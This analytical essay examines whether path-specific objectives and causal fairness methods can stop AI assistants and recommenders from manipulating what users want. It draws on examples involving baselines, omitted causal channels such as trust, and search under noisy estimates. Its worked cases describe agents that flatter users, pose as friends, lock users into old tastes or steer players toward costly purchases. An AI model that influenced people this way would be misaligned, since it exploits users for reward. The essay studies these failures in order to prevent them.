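If an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on 101-step goals, the error is at most about 0.07 for an event with even odds. For an event that happens 1% of the time, the error can be as large as 0.015, which is more than the probability itself. An agent could therefore be very capable and still have a poor model of a rare but serious reaction to its messages. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results, and it doesn't show that an agent uses the model to make decisions.

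Richens and colleagues list path-specific objectives among the safety proposals that need an accurate model of the world, and suggest that extracted models could help. But they point out that a model of how one state leads to the next may not show which of two variables in the same state causes the other. A developer who wants to cut the causal link between a user's circumstances and their preferences needs to know which causes the other.

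Nayebi (2026) extends the result in *What Capable Agents Must Know* to agents that do well only on average and sometimes choose at random. He also proves that even a perfect model of what each action leads to does not, in general, determine what would have happened to the same person under two different actions. The assistant could know that exactly 60% of users join the club after a suggestion and 30% join without one, and still not know how many would join either way. The path-specific objective depends on that number, which can be calculated only with a model that specifies how the same random influences play out under both actions.

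The interventional score needs only the two percentages and the effect of membership on what people want. An extracted model could supply these if the agent could observe everything relevant, including users' preferences. Nayebi shows that when part of the world is hidden, an agent that performs well must still keep track of what it needs to make predictions. But different hidden processes can produce the same observations, so the agent's performance doesn't reveal which one is real.

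## What counts as not influencing someone?

Even with a perfect world model, a developer must choose the reference action a′, because Z(a′) defines what the user's preferences would have been without the agent's influence. This choice is easiest in medicine. In the HIV study by Nabi and colleagues, a′ is a drug that patients in the records had taken, so the researchers could see how reliably those patients took it. A clinic that doubts the figures can prescribe the drug and count the missed doses.

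The hotline compares each family with the same family under another race. Nobody can observe that second case, and *Pragmatic Fairness* (2023) objects that the method depends on changing the sensitive attribute (here, race), when an agency needs to know what it can achieve with the actions it has. But the data include families of both races, so there are only a few possible references for the comparison.

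The choice of reference race can still change the direct effect. Suppose the agency visits 50% of families of race s with a drug record and 20% of those without one. For race s′, the figures are 40% and 30%. If the analyst uses s′ as the reference and half of families would have a record under s′, the agency visits 35% of them whichever race it reacts to, so the direct effect is zero. If the analyst uses s as the reference and 80% would have a record under s, the agency visits 44% when it reacts to s and 38% when it reacts to s′, a gap of 6 points. An analyst can calculate both effects, as Yu and colleagues did for résumés.

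To tell whether an assistant has influenced people, its developer needs to know what they would have wanted under a policy that may never have run. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define influence as any departure from how a person's preferences would have evolved if the system had always done nothing. They acknowledge that "doing nothing" is hard to pin down in practice. For example, someone without this assistant might still use a rival company's AI.

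### Policy, state and frozen baselines

Each of the three baselines that Farquhar and colleagues suggest suits a different situation:

| Baseline | Value of Z used for later steps | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | What would follow if a trusted policy ran from now on | The developer can simulate the whole system |
| State | What an assumed rule for changes in Z predicts | The developer knows how Z usually changes |
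| Frozen | Z as it is now | The developer can record Z and expects it to change little |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three and regard the other two as heuristics. But the policy baseline requires a policy worth trusting. In their 2022 study of recommenders, Carroll and colleagues wanted "natural" preferences to mean those of a user who knew about all the available content and had full control over their own development. No such user exists, so they used random recommendations as an approximation.

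Suppose a recommender shows everyone topic A or topic B, and earns 1 point for each user whose taste it matches. At present, 30% of users want B. That share would rise to 60% if nobody interfered, and to 90% if an older system built to maximise engagement kept running.

| Baseline | Users who want B | Score for showing A | Score for showing B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 30% | 0.7 | 0.3 | A |
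| Natural drift | 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
| Older system | 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 | B |

The recommender cannot affect any of these percentages, so in all three cases it gains nothing by changing what people want. The proof by Farquhar and colleagues covers the last row too, but there the recommender serves people as if the older system had finished changing what they want, so past manipulation sets the standard for good service. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for long interactions that turn a system's aims into its users' wishes. A developer who picks the older system as the baseline does the same with that system's aims.

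The choice under natural drift also depends on a forecast. If the true figure were 49% instead of 60%, the recommender should show A.

### When an agent can move its own baseline

The baseline must not depend on anything the agent's action affects. A developer can break this rule by accident, for example by updating a frozen baseline every month and training the recommender on the total of its monthly scores. Suppose showing B in the first month permanently raises the share of users who want it from 30% to 90%, while showing A leaves the share at 30%. Over four months, showing A earns 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, and showing B earns 0.3 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.0. The recommender therefore scores higher by changing users' preferences, even though each month's score uses preferences recorded at the start of that month. To remove the incentive, the developer has to score the first month's choice with the original preferences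 in all four months, which gives B only 4 × 0.3 = 1.2.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that if the baseline is whatever the agent's own actions will do to people, the objective becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Decoupled approval comes close to this because its baseline is the agent's current policy, but it draws a separate action from that policy, which removes the incentive to influence people. Training may still fail to converge.

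If the baseline is the previous version of the agent, the new version can't change it, but influence can still build up from one version to the next. Suppose 60% of users would want B under natural drift, and each version, as a side effect of showing B, raises that share 10 points above its baseline. The first version raises it to 70%, the second to 80% and the third to 90%. A developer who compares each version only with the one before sees a change of 10 points every time, although the total is 30. If training rewards the agent for how later versions perform, the agent gains by influencing people now, because that shifts the baseline for its successors.

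### Influence already in the records

Fair policies have a similar problem when old records contain discrimination. Nabi and colleagues call this "retrospective bias" and correct for it with the fair world. An agent's developer could try a similar correction by estimating what people would want if the older system had never existed. But the fairness correction has a definite target, zero effect of race along the forbidden paths. Past influences always shape people's preferences, so the developer has no similar target for deciding which influences to remove.

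Turning the older system off may not remove its influence either. In an experiment described in The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing*, researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues favoured by Republicans, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Those who switched to the chronological feed showed no comparable change, according to La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador*. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and many kept following them after switching it off. Before the experiment, 76% of participants already used the algorithmic feed, so a chronological baseline that started today would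 include much of the algorithm's past influence.

Chatbots may have similar effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations shifted people's moral judgments, and the shifts lasted for 14 days. If a developer recorded users' values during those two weeks and froze them, the frozen values would include another chatbot's influence.

The X experiment also suggests a better way to choose a baseline. A developer can run its reference policy on a random group of users and measure what happens to them, which would provide data similar to the HIV study's records of the reference drug. This still can't show what any one person would have wanted under both policies, and it works only for influence that begins after the random assignment.

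### People who want to change

A frozen baseline has practical advantages. The developer doesn't need a forecast or a trusted policy, and later manipulation can't affect a record made today. Using this baseline also respects what people say they want now. But people can have good reasons to change, and many see a tutor or therapist to help them change.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them. In another example, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories before the change, but always does afterwards. If the developer records his preferences after the change, the system's best policy is to keep him a conspiracy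 theorist, and to convert him again if he somehow returns to his old self. Regular retraining may not help, because Bob will keep asking for more conspiracy theories.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this kind of lock-in when the world is changing too. At each step, an assistant pulls its user towards a record of their past values with strength k, and the record catches up with the user at rate λ. Meanwhile, experience pulls the user towards the values that suit current conditions, at rate w. If those conditions change at a steady speed v, the user ends up behind them by

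(k + λ)v / (λw)

With the paper's default parameters, k = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the user is 40v behind, compared with 20v without an assistant. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions that each moment has a best set of values and that the assistant pulls people back. An agent with a path-specific objective has no incentive to pull people back, but if it keeps serving their old tastes, it may keep them attached to those tastes as a side effect. Updating the record faster shortens the lag but also lets more of the assistant's earlier influence into the baseline.

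Natural drift avoids some of this by letting people change as they would have anyway. But the agent gets no credit for helping someone improve beyond that. A student who would never have learned to enjoy mathematics without a tutor counts as someone who doesn't enjoy it, however well the tutor teaches.

Carroll and colleagues argue that natural drift can also reward harmful influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life. Left alone, he never becomes a poet and keeps the ambition. An assistant scored by the preferences he would have had without its influence therefore pushes him into poetry, and he is miserable.

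This seems to contradict the proof that a path-specific objective removes the incentive to control preferences, but the two papers define incentives differently. For Carroll and colleagues, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how preferences evolve, even as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues count an incentive only if the agent gains from the change. The assistant gains from the man becoming a poet and not from his new dislike of poetry, but the choice of definition doesn't change how unhappy he ends up.

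Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for people whose preferences change. All eight either allow undesirable influence or are so cautious that inaction is often the only acceptable policy. One of the cautious ones requires preferences to evolve exactly as they would have done under inaction. Another, ParetoUD, permits influence as long as every version of the person considers the result at least as good as inaction:

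E[Y_z(π)] ≥ E[Y_z(inaction)] for every reachable z

Here Y_z is the total reward as judged by someone in state z. ParetoUD would allow teaching that the student would welcome both before and after. It forbids turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because the original Bob objects. But many valuable changes also look bad to the person beforehand. If we replace the conspiracy theories with exercise that Bob hates until he is fit, the reward numbers stay the same, so ParetoUD still forbids the change, even though many people would welcome it. Carroll and colleagues point out more generally that the mathematical structure alone may not determine which influence is acceptable.

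### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change people and propose limits on how much. In the notation used here, the gap at time t is the distance between a person's expected state under the agent's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[Z_t(π)], E[Z_t(π₀)])

The gaps must total no more than a budget B, and no single gap may exceed a cap δ. This is an influence constraint, so it could rule out the flattering shop assistant that a path-specific objective allows. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline for education. An AI tutor could then change a pupil as much as a human tutor would and use none of the budget.

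The budget is only as good as its baseline, however. Suppose that three recommenders lead to different shares of users wanting topic B over three months:

| Recommender | Users who want B, by month | Total gap from natural drift | Total gap from older system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves users alone | 40%, 50%, 60% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Pushes gently | 45%, 60%, 75% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Older system | 50%, 70%, 90% | 0.6 | 0 |

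With a budget of 0.4, the older system exceeds the limit when the baseline is natural drift. If the older system is itself the baseline, the recommender that leaves users alone exceeds the limit, because the constraint counts an end to manipulation as influence. The path-specific objective never penalises an agent for leaving people alone, though a bad baseline can still lead it to the wrong choice.

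The formula also counts a lasting change again at every step. A shift of 0.1 that persists uses up a budget of 0.4 in four months, even if the agent does nothing more. This is appropriate for a recommender that permanently shortens people's attention spans, which is Kanwal and Tran's example of harmful influence. But it also penalizes a tutor who teaches better than the baseline, because good teaching is supposed to have lasting effects.

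Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. They argue that protecting someone's agency in such cases may require intervening. They combine the budget with other constraints, including one that forbids the system from increasing errors in the factual beliefs behind people's preferences. They leave the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline policy for others to decide.

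### Judging the method of influence

Most people would judge a tutor or a salesperson by how they change someone's mind, not only by how much. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons a person consciously evaluates, from manipulation, which often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits emotional weaknesses. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a similar rule among the values it sets out for training a model: evidence, demonstration and sound argument are legitimate ways to influence people, while dark patterns and undisclosed nudging are not.

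A path-specific objective that cuts every path from the agent to a user's preferences gives the agent no credit for either kind of influence. But the hotline graph includes a permitted mediator M, which the usual agent graph lacks. A developer could let M stand for the reasons a user has considered, keep the path A → M → Z open, and cut only the direct arrow A → Z. The score would be Y(a, Z(a′, M(a))). There is no recanting witness, because the only cut arrow starts at the action.

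The developer would then have to measure M, which means working out from a conversation whether the user was persuaded by the evidence or by the flattery that came with it. The agent would also regain an incentive to change what people want, as long as it did so by argument. For example, the shop's assistant could gain by presenting only the true facts that favour the shop's own brand. Fair policies carry a similar risk, because a permitted mediator such as a criminal record can result from discrimination.

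### Who may choose the baseline

Nabi and colleagues would involve the public as well as experts in choosing the hotline's baseline. In medicine, researchers and doctors can choose the reference drug, and a patient who dislikes the resulting prescription can refuse it. An assistant's developer usually chooses the baseline alone, often without users knowing that there is a choice. The developer may also profit from a baseline that treats past influence as normal. Carroll and colleagues warn that commercial incentives will often conflict with users' well-being. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of which states to protect a complicated ethical decision, but don't say who should make it.

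Public opinion offers only limited guidance. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions. Others worried about bias but disagreed about its direction, with some complaining of a Western or white male viewpoint and others of a "woke/liberal" one. A baseline that seems neutral to one group may therefore look like influence to another.

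Users could choose the baseline themselves, but their answers may depend on when they are asked. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that Americans prefer chronological to algorithmic feeds by 46% to 26%, while the heaviest users prefer algorithmic ones by 44% to 38%. People who like algorithmic feeds may use social media more, or heavy use may make people like them. If use changes the preference, a company that asks its existing users to choose the baseline lets its own system influence the answer.

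Asking people before they start using a system avoids this, but it gives their earlier selves authority over their later ones. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to give weight to the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Someone would still have to set the weights, and the assistant's behaviour helps determine who Alice becomes.

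## What happens when the causal model leaves out a channel of influence?

A baseline protects only the human states that the developer includes in the graph and marks as Z. The developer may leave out a variable, such as the user's trust in the assistant, or an arrow, such as one from the user's mood to what they buy. They may also include a variable but fail to mark it as Z. Farquhar and colleagues list this among the obstacles to using their method, because it is unclear what the variables should be in real settings.

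### What an omission does to a fairness estimate

Suppose race affects hotline visits partly through neighbourhood, and this path raises the chance of a visit by 4 percentage points for families of one race. If the analyst leaves neighbourhood out of the graph, those 4 points count as part of the direct effect, because the direct effect is whatever doesn't pass through a listed mediator. Nabi and colleagues forbid every path from race to the decision except those through the permitted facts M, so their constraint rules out the 4 points just as it rules out prejudice. Policymakers may find this too strict, but the missing variable doesn't give the agency a new way to discriminate.

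An omitted channel can still hide discrimination if its effect runs opposite to the discrimination. If prejudice adds 4 points and the omitted channel subtracts 4, the estimated direct effect is zero.

The analyst could also mistakenly record neighbourhood as part of a family's background, X. The estimate then compares families of different races within the same neighbourhood, so it leaves out the 4 points, and the policy can use neighbourhood freely. This could easily happen with a tool like New York's, which scores families partly on borough and zoning area.

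A direct effect includes every channel that the causal graph doesn't separate out. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that offered low-income American families vouchers to move to less poor areas. Their only mediator was neighbourhood poverty. They estimated that the offer worsened the mental health of at least 27% of adults through the direct path, counting any worsening, however small. That path could include losing touch with friends or the stress of moving.

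Hidden common causes, such as depression in the HIV study, produce a different kind of error. Suppose 25% of the patients who reliably take the reference drug are depressed, but only 10% of those who reliably take a harsher drug are, because depressed patients stop taking it sooner. The path-specific score for the harsher drug should describe the first group but is calculated from the second group's health records. If depression lowers the health score by 0.4, the estimate for reliable patients is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 too high.

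*MediPFN* (2026) gives this calculation as a general limit. The error is at most the hidden cause's largest effect on the outcome, multiplied by the largest difference in how common that cause is between the two groups at the same mediator value. In one of the paper's simulations, these figures were 1.563 and 0.213, so the error could not exceed about 0.33. Assigning the drugs at random wouldn't remove the error, because patients would still decide whether to take them.

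### How statisticians allow for hidden causes

An analyst who can't measure a hidden cause can use sensitivity analysis to ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, apply this method to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores. They start with a graph that has no hidden causes and train a predictor that is fair if the graph is right, using only the parts of the earlier grades and test scores that race doesn't explain.

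Kilbertus and colleagues suppose that a hidden cause links those two parts, with a correlation of at most p. For each value of p, they refit the causal model, work out what each student's record would have been under another race, and measure how much the prediction changes. Experts can then judge whether a correlation large enough to cause serious unfairness is plausible. With more than two variables, the worst case may not have every correlation at its maximum, so they search for it by gradient ascent. They did this with a survey of UK National Health Service staff.

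In both datasets, the fair predictor's worst-case unfairness stayed below the scores of two ordinary predictors, one of which did not use race. But the scores are not directly comparable, because Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, not by how much those predictions would change if a student's race were different.

Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, limit the error in a nested counterfactual using two numbers that the analyst chooses. In each treatment group, the error is at most

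σ √[k(g − 1)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the recorded variables don't explain, and k is the largest share of that part's variance that the hidden cause could account for. The largest factor by which learning someone's mediator value could multiply the probability of any value of the hidden cause is g. If σ is 1, k is 0.25 and g is 1.25, the limit is 0.25 per group, or 0.5 for both together. Only σ can be estimated from the data.

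An analyst who doesn't want to choose such numbers can report a range. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, call a range valid if the true value can't lie outside it, and sharp if the true value could equal either end. They show that when hidden causes affect both the mediator and the outcome, splitting the treatment into separate components, like nicotine and smoke, gives the same range as comparing counterfactual worlds.

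Even without hidden causes, some effects can only be estimated as a range, for the same reason as in the cycling club example. If 50% of people do well without a treatment and 60% do well with it, the treatment may have harmed anywhere from 0% to 40% of people. Yan and colleagues calculate ranges of this kind for each path. In the voucher study, the estimated share of adults harmed through neighbourhood poverty was between 4% and 94%. These ranges assume that the graph is correct and that there are no hidden common causes, so they don't account for an omitted channel.

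### An agent gets credit for whatever is not marked as Z

In a fairness analysis, naming a mediator permits race to act through it. In a path-specific objective, naming a state as Z stops the agent from getting credit for influence through it. A channel that nobody thought of is therefore forbidden in the first case and allowed in the second:

| Where the channel is recorded | Race's effect through neighbourhood | Assistant's gain through trust |
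|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Forbidden | Credited |
| With everything else (X) | Allowed | Credited |
| As the named mediator (M or Z) | Allowed | Not credited |

The dangerous gaps in an agent's graph are missing channels that lead from the action to the reward without passing through Z. Some other gaps do no harm. Suppose the shop's assistant can change which brand customers prefer in a way nobody anticipated, such as by introducing them to fans of the brand. The score still uses the reference value of brand preference, so the assistant gets no credit for the change. A hidden common cause can make the scores inaccurate, but it doesn't restore the incentive, because the assistant can't affect it.

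Farquhar and colleagues deliberately left one such channel open in the recommender experiment because they had no objection to loyalty earned by good service. In their graph, arrows run from the recommendation to loyalty, then to which users visit, and then to clicks, so the recommender can have an incentive to build loyalty. In the simulation, users become more loyal only when they click on an article, so the recommender can build loyalty only by recommending articles they want to read. A real service could also build it with daily streaks or constant notifications, or by making lonely people depend on the service for company.

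Even in the simulation, loyalty affects who uses the service. A path-specific agent can therefore still gain through loyalty by attracting predictable users, who click more. Farquhar and colleagues are right that the agent has no incentive to make users' tastes more predictable, but wrong that it has no incentive to attract predictable users.

A developer could easily overlook other channels. Customers who trust an assistant may follow its advice without checking it. Someone in an anxious mood may buy insurance they don't need, and the mood may have passed by the time anyone surveys them. Habit can keep people opening an app long after they stop enjoying it, without changing any preference the developer measures.

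Influence can also pass through people and machines that the graph leaves out. An assistant that helps a customer write to their partner might persuade the partner to buy something too. It might also leave notes in a shared document that another company's AI system reads before placing an order. Farquhar and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a second agent uses a measure of the first agent's performance, and they suggest treating that measure as delicate.

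Marking every human state as Z would close many of these channels, but it would also remove the credit for most of what makes an assistant useful. The assistant might then learn nothing, like the player in the betting game.

### Winning a customer's trust

In the shop example, good service scored 3.6. Suppose the assistant can't flatter the customer but can pose as a friend. This brings in 2 directly and another 5 because customers buy more from a friend they trust. The developer's graph includes brand preference but not trust. Every score below includes 0.6 for brand preference at its reference level.

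| Action | Direct pay | Gain through trust | Score if the graph omits trust | Score if trust is part of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Good service | 3 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Posing as a friend | 2 | 5 | 7.6 | 2.6 |

The assistant poses as a friend only because the graph omits trust. The developer can still correctly prove that the assistant has no incentive to change brand preferences.

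Suppose an auditor uses the same graph to study a shop whose staff already pose as friends. The auditor reports that, apart from any influence on customers, posing as friends earns 7 more than plain advice, when the correct figure is 2. This error of 5 doesn't change how the staff behave. But when a developer trains an assistant with the same graph, the error determines which action the assistant takes. Among actions that are otherwise equally good, training favours the one that gains most through channels the developer missed.

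The contrast with fair policies is only partial, because an agency also optimises its policy. If the analyst records neighbourhood as a background variable, the optimiser can use it to recover some of the performance that the agency was supposed to give up under the constraint on race.

### Training against the worst case

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, train a predictor to stay fair despite hidden causes. The user chooses how strong the hidden causes might be. The method then calculates the highest and lowest values each unfair effect could have, and training pushes both towards zero.

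In one simulation, the direct effect of the sensitive attribute could be as large as 0.14 for an unconstrained predictor, 0.06 for one trained to be fair on the assumption of no hidden causes, and 0.01 for the robust version. Their accuracy, measured as the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.82, 0.79 and 0.76 respectively, where guessing scores 0.5. Across eight simulated settings, the robust predictor scored between 0.03 and 0.28 lower than the ordinary fair one. In the worst setting, the ordinary fair predictor scored 0.80 and the robust one scored 0.52.

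The loss of accuracy was smaller on real data. Schröder and colleagues predicted the prison sentences of American drug offenders, with race as the sensitive attribute. The robust predictor's average squared error was about 50% higher than the unconstrained predictor's, but most of the increase seems to come from requiring fairness at all. Assuming stronger hidden causes added very little error to a predictor already constrained to be fair.

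An assistant's developer could try something similar by subtracting from each action's score the most it might gain through channels the model omits, but this doesn't change which action scores highest if the amount is the same for every action. With a limit of 6 for every action, good service scores −2.4 and posing as a friend scores 1.6, so the assistant still poses as a friend. Schröder and colleagues don't have this problem because a fairness constraint has a fixed target of zero, and a wider range makes that target harder to meet.

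The developer therefore needs a separate limit for each action. If the limit is 0.5 for good service and 6 for posing as a friend, the scores are 3.1 and 1.6, so the assistant provides good service. A cautious limit can also rule out harmless actions. Suppose a new repair guide would bring in 6 directly and gain nothing through trust, but nobody has tried it, so the developer sets its limit at 6 too. Its score drops from 6.6 to 0.6, so the assistant provides good service instead, and the shop earns 3 less than it would have with the guide.

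These limits are hard to set. Suppose trust is worth 6.25 in extra sales per customer, and posing as a friend raises the chance of trust by 0.8, which gives the gain of 5. An expert might estimate the 6.25, but the 0.8 depends on the action, and the assistant may find actions that no expert has considered. If the expert instead sets every action's limit at 6.25, the most that trust could be worth, the ranking doesn't change. In a fairness study, the hidden cause usually exists before anyone makes a decision, so experts can at least compare it with similar causes they have measured.

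Another option is to copy the default from fair policies and credit the assistant only for what it achieves through a permitted mediator. If M is whether the assistant solved the customer's problem, the score is Y(a′, M(a)), the reward with M as it would be under the assistant's action and everything else as it would be under plain advice. If all the direct pay in the table comes from solving problems, good service scores 3.6 and posing as a friend scores 2.6, even if nobody has thought of trust as a channel. The assistant also gets credit for loyalty that customers feel because it solved their problem, but not for loyalty it gains in other ways, which is close to the distinction Farquhar and colleagues wanted.

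With this score, the assistant gets no credit for any benefit the developer forgot to list. The developer also needs a measure of M that the assistant can't inflate. If the shop asks customers whether the assistant solved their problem, those who think of it as a friend may say yes even when it didn't.

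## Does the constraint survive strong optimisation?

Even if the developer's graph is correct and includes every channel, the assistant can search through thousands or millions of possible messages for the one with the highest path-specific score. A wider search can turn up messages that change people more. A hotline agency can search through just as many screening rules, but a wider search doesn't make it easier for a rule to react to race.

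### Before the decision and after it

A family's race and record already exist when a call comes in, so the agency can hide both from any screening rule, whether a clerk wrote it or a computer picked it from a million candidates. Nabi and colleagues take Theorem 2 to cover any policy, and its proof likewise starts from the fact that M comes before every decision.

The order helps less when there are several decisions. A first visit might put a parent's drug use on record, and that record could count as a permitted fact at the second decision. In an appendix, Nabi and colleagues handle this by also adjusting the model of each later set of facts, given the earlier decisions and outcomes. But their method doesn't hide the outcome of the first visit from the second decision. If caseworkers were harsher with families of one race on that visit, race can affect the second decision through that outcome.

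An assistant's developer faces this difficulty from the first message, because the user's later preferences come after that message. Proposition 1 rules out an incentive to control Z in the modified model, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that the trained policy may still systematically affect Z in the real world as a side effect. Unlike the agency's guarantee, which limits what a rule can do, the developer's covers only what the assistant can gain.

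### Picking the best of many estimates

The developer also has to estimate each score. Suppose that each plan's estimated score is its true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The plan with the highest estimate will usually have a positive error, because a positive error helps a plan to come first, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

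In the shop example, suppose the developer knows that good service scores exactly 3.6. The assistant also considers some new plans, each really worth 0.6, the same as plain advice. If σ is 1, a new plan scores higher than good service whenever its error is above 3.

| New plans | Average of the largest error | Chance that a new plan beats good service |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 1.3% |
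| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86σ | Nearly 100% |

The largest error grows slowly with the number of plans. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit of σ√(2 ln N) for N plans, which is 5.26σ for a million. But good service has a fixed lead of 3, and the errors become large enough to overcome it somewhere between ten and a thousand plans.

A doctor choosing between two drugs faces a much smaller average loss than the shop does. If the drugs are equally good, the doctor will overestimate the chosen one by 0.56σ on average, but the patient loses nothing. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing treatments after randomised experiments, points out that minimising regret only requires picking the better treatment, not accurately estimating its benefit. If one drug is far better, the doctor will rarely choose the other. The average loss peaks at 0.24σ, when the drugs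 differ by about 1.1σ. With a thousand new plans, the shop loses 3σ about 74% of the time, for an average loss of 2.2σ.

The shop is a hard case because none of the new plans is any good. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for the share of a winner's apparent advantage that is real. If true scores vary as much as the errors do, that share is half, so a wider search finds better plans as well as larger errors.

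Hu and Tang tested this on language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instructions if it scored higher on a small set of test questions. After the first round, most rewrites made the model worse. In a pre-registered study, the final instructions scored higher on those questions than on new ones, by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

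Testing the starting and current instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection removed the average bias from the reported gain. An assistant's developer could similarly rescore the winning plan with a model trained on separate data. This won't help if both models make the same mistake, for example because neither was trained on data about how lonely customers respond to flattery. Learned models can overestimate scores by a lot in practice. The model of users that Carroll and colleagues trained gave one recommender trained on it more than double its true score.

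### When errors are not independent

Fair policies can also come from a very wide search. In the synthetic test by Nabi and colleagues, the rule for the first of two decisions had at least six coefficients, and each could take 13 values. That gives more than 4.8 million possible rules, compared with two options in a choice between two drugs.

But these rules' errors are far from independent. Two rules that differ slightly in one coefficient treat nearly every family the same way, and the analyst scores both on the same data, so they share most of their error. Shared error moves both scores equally, so it can't change which is higher. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.75, the average largest error would be half the figure in the table. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) similarly cautions that programs that search for better prompts generate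 proposals that resemble one another, so these amount to fewer independent comparisons than the raw count.

An assistant's plans may overlap in the same way, since a million messages could include many rewordings of the same offer. If the plans mostly share the same errors, counting them separately exaggerates the problem.

Errors can also be worse than random noise if they favour a particular kind of action. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, where the scoring rule overrates two rare, poor ones. The system draws n outputs at random and keeps the one with the highest score. As n increases, average true quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10, because a large enough sample nearly always contains the most overrated output. A developer who tested only small values of n would conclude that more search was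 safe. In a second version, where the largest error is on a common output, selection makes quality worse than it is without search.

### When preferences and rewards share information

The most worrying errors for an assistant's developer are those that favour influence. Farquhar and colleagues connect their stability condition to a problem Armstrong and Gorman raised in 2021. If Z and the reward carry information about each other, an agent may systematically influence Z without an incentive to do so.

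Armstrong and Gorman's example is a mobile game that chooses an opponent for each new player and is designed to get the player to buy expensive weapons. A player who loses to someone with a flashy mace may come away thinking maces are better than swords, although the two are equally good. The designer therefore protects Z, the player's opinion of the weapons, and scores each match as if that opinion had not changed.

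But a match also teaches the player how to fight, which the designer has no wish to prevent, and a player who faces a mace learns something about using one. Suppose a sword costs 5 and a mace costs 9:

| Opponent's weapon | Player's opinion (Z) | Skill learned | Player spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Both equally good | Sword | 5 |
| Mace | Mace is better | Mace | 9 |
| Mace | Both equally good | Mace | Never observed |

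To score the opponent with the mace, the agent has to fill in the last row. If opinions determine what players buy, the answer is 5, and the objective works as intended. If skills determine it, the answer is 9. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. An agent that learns the skills explanation will choose the opponent with the mace every time, just as an agent trained to manipulate players would, even though the graph is correct and the agent has no incentive to change opinions.

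A doctor is less likely to face this gap. In the earlier drug example, 40% of patients took the strong drug properly, so the records show how well it works for people who do. If the missing combination appears in the game, it may come from unusual players. Someone might see no advantage in a mace but buy one because it looks good, and the agent would then choose everyone's opponents based on that player.

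Everitt and colleagues, whose incentive test the example targets, accept that an agent without an incentive to influence a variable can still do so as a side effect. They added the word "instrumental" to "control incentive" to make this distinction clearer. They think the test still identifies what an agent could use to get more reward. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't prevent the side effect in the example, where the player ends up with an overpriced mace.

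Another reply is that matches can raise spending in many other ways. For instance, an opponent might take everything the player owns, so the player has to buy replacements. Anyone who objects to that too is objecting to the goal of maximising purchases, which protecting opinions won't fix.

The designer could also protect the player's skill. Opinion and skill would then both take the values they have after a match against a sword, a combination that does occur in the data. But a designer who protected everything a match can change would do no better than choosing opponents at random.

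### Influence can grow without any error

Even with perfect estimates, a wider search can lead to more influence. Suppose that direct reward and influence on preferences are normally distributed across an assistant's possible messages, with a correlation of 0.3. The assistant picks the message with the highest direct reward. If it has two messages, its choice will on average be 0.17 standard deviations more influential than a typical message. With ten messages the figure is 0.46, with a thousand it is 0.97, and with a million it is 1.46.

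The assistant gains nothing from this extra influence, which comes only from the correlation. A wider search would leave influence unchanged if the correlation were zero, and would reduce it if the correlation were negative.

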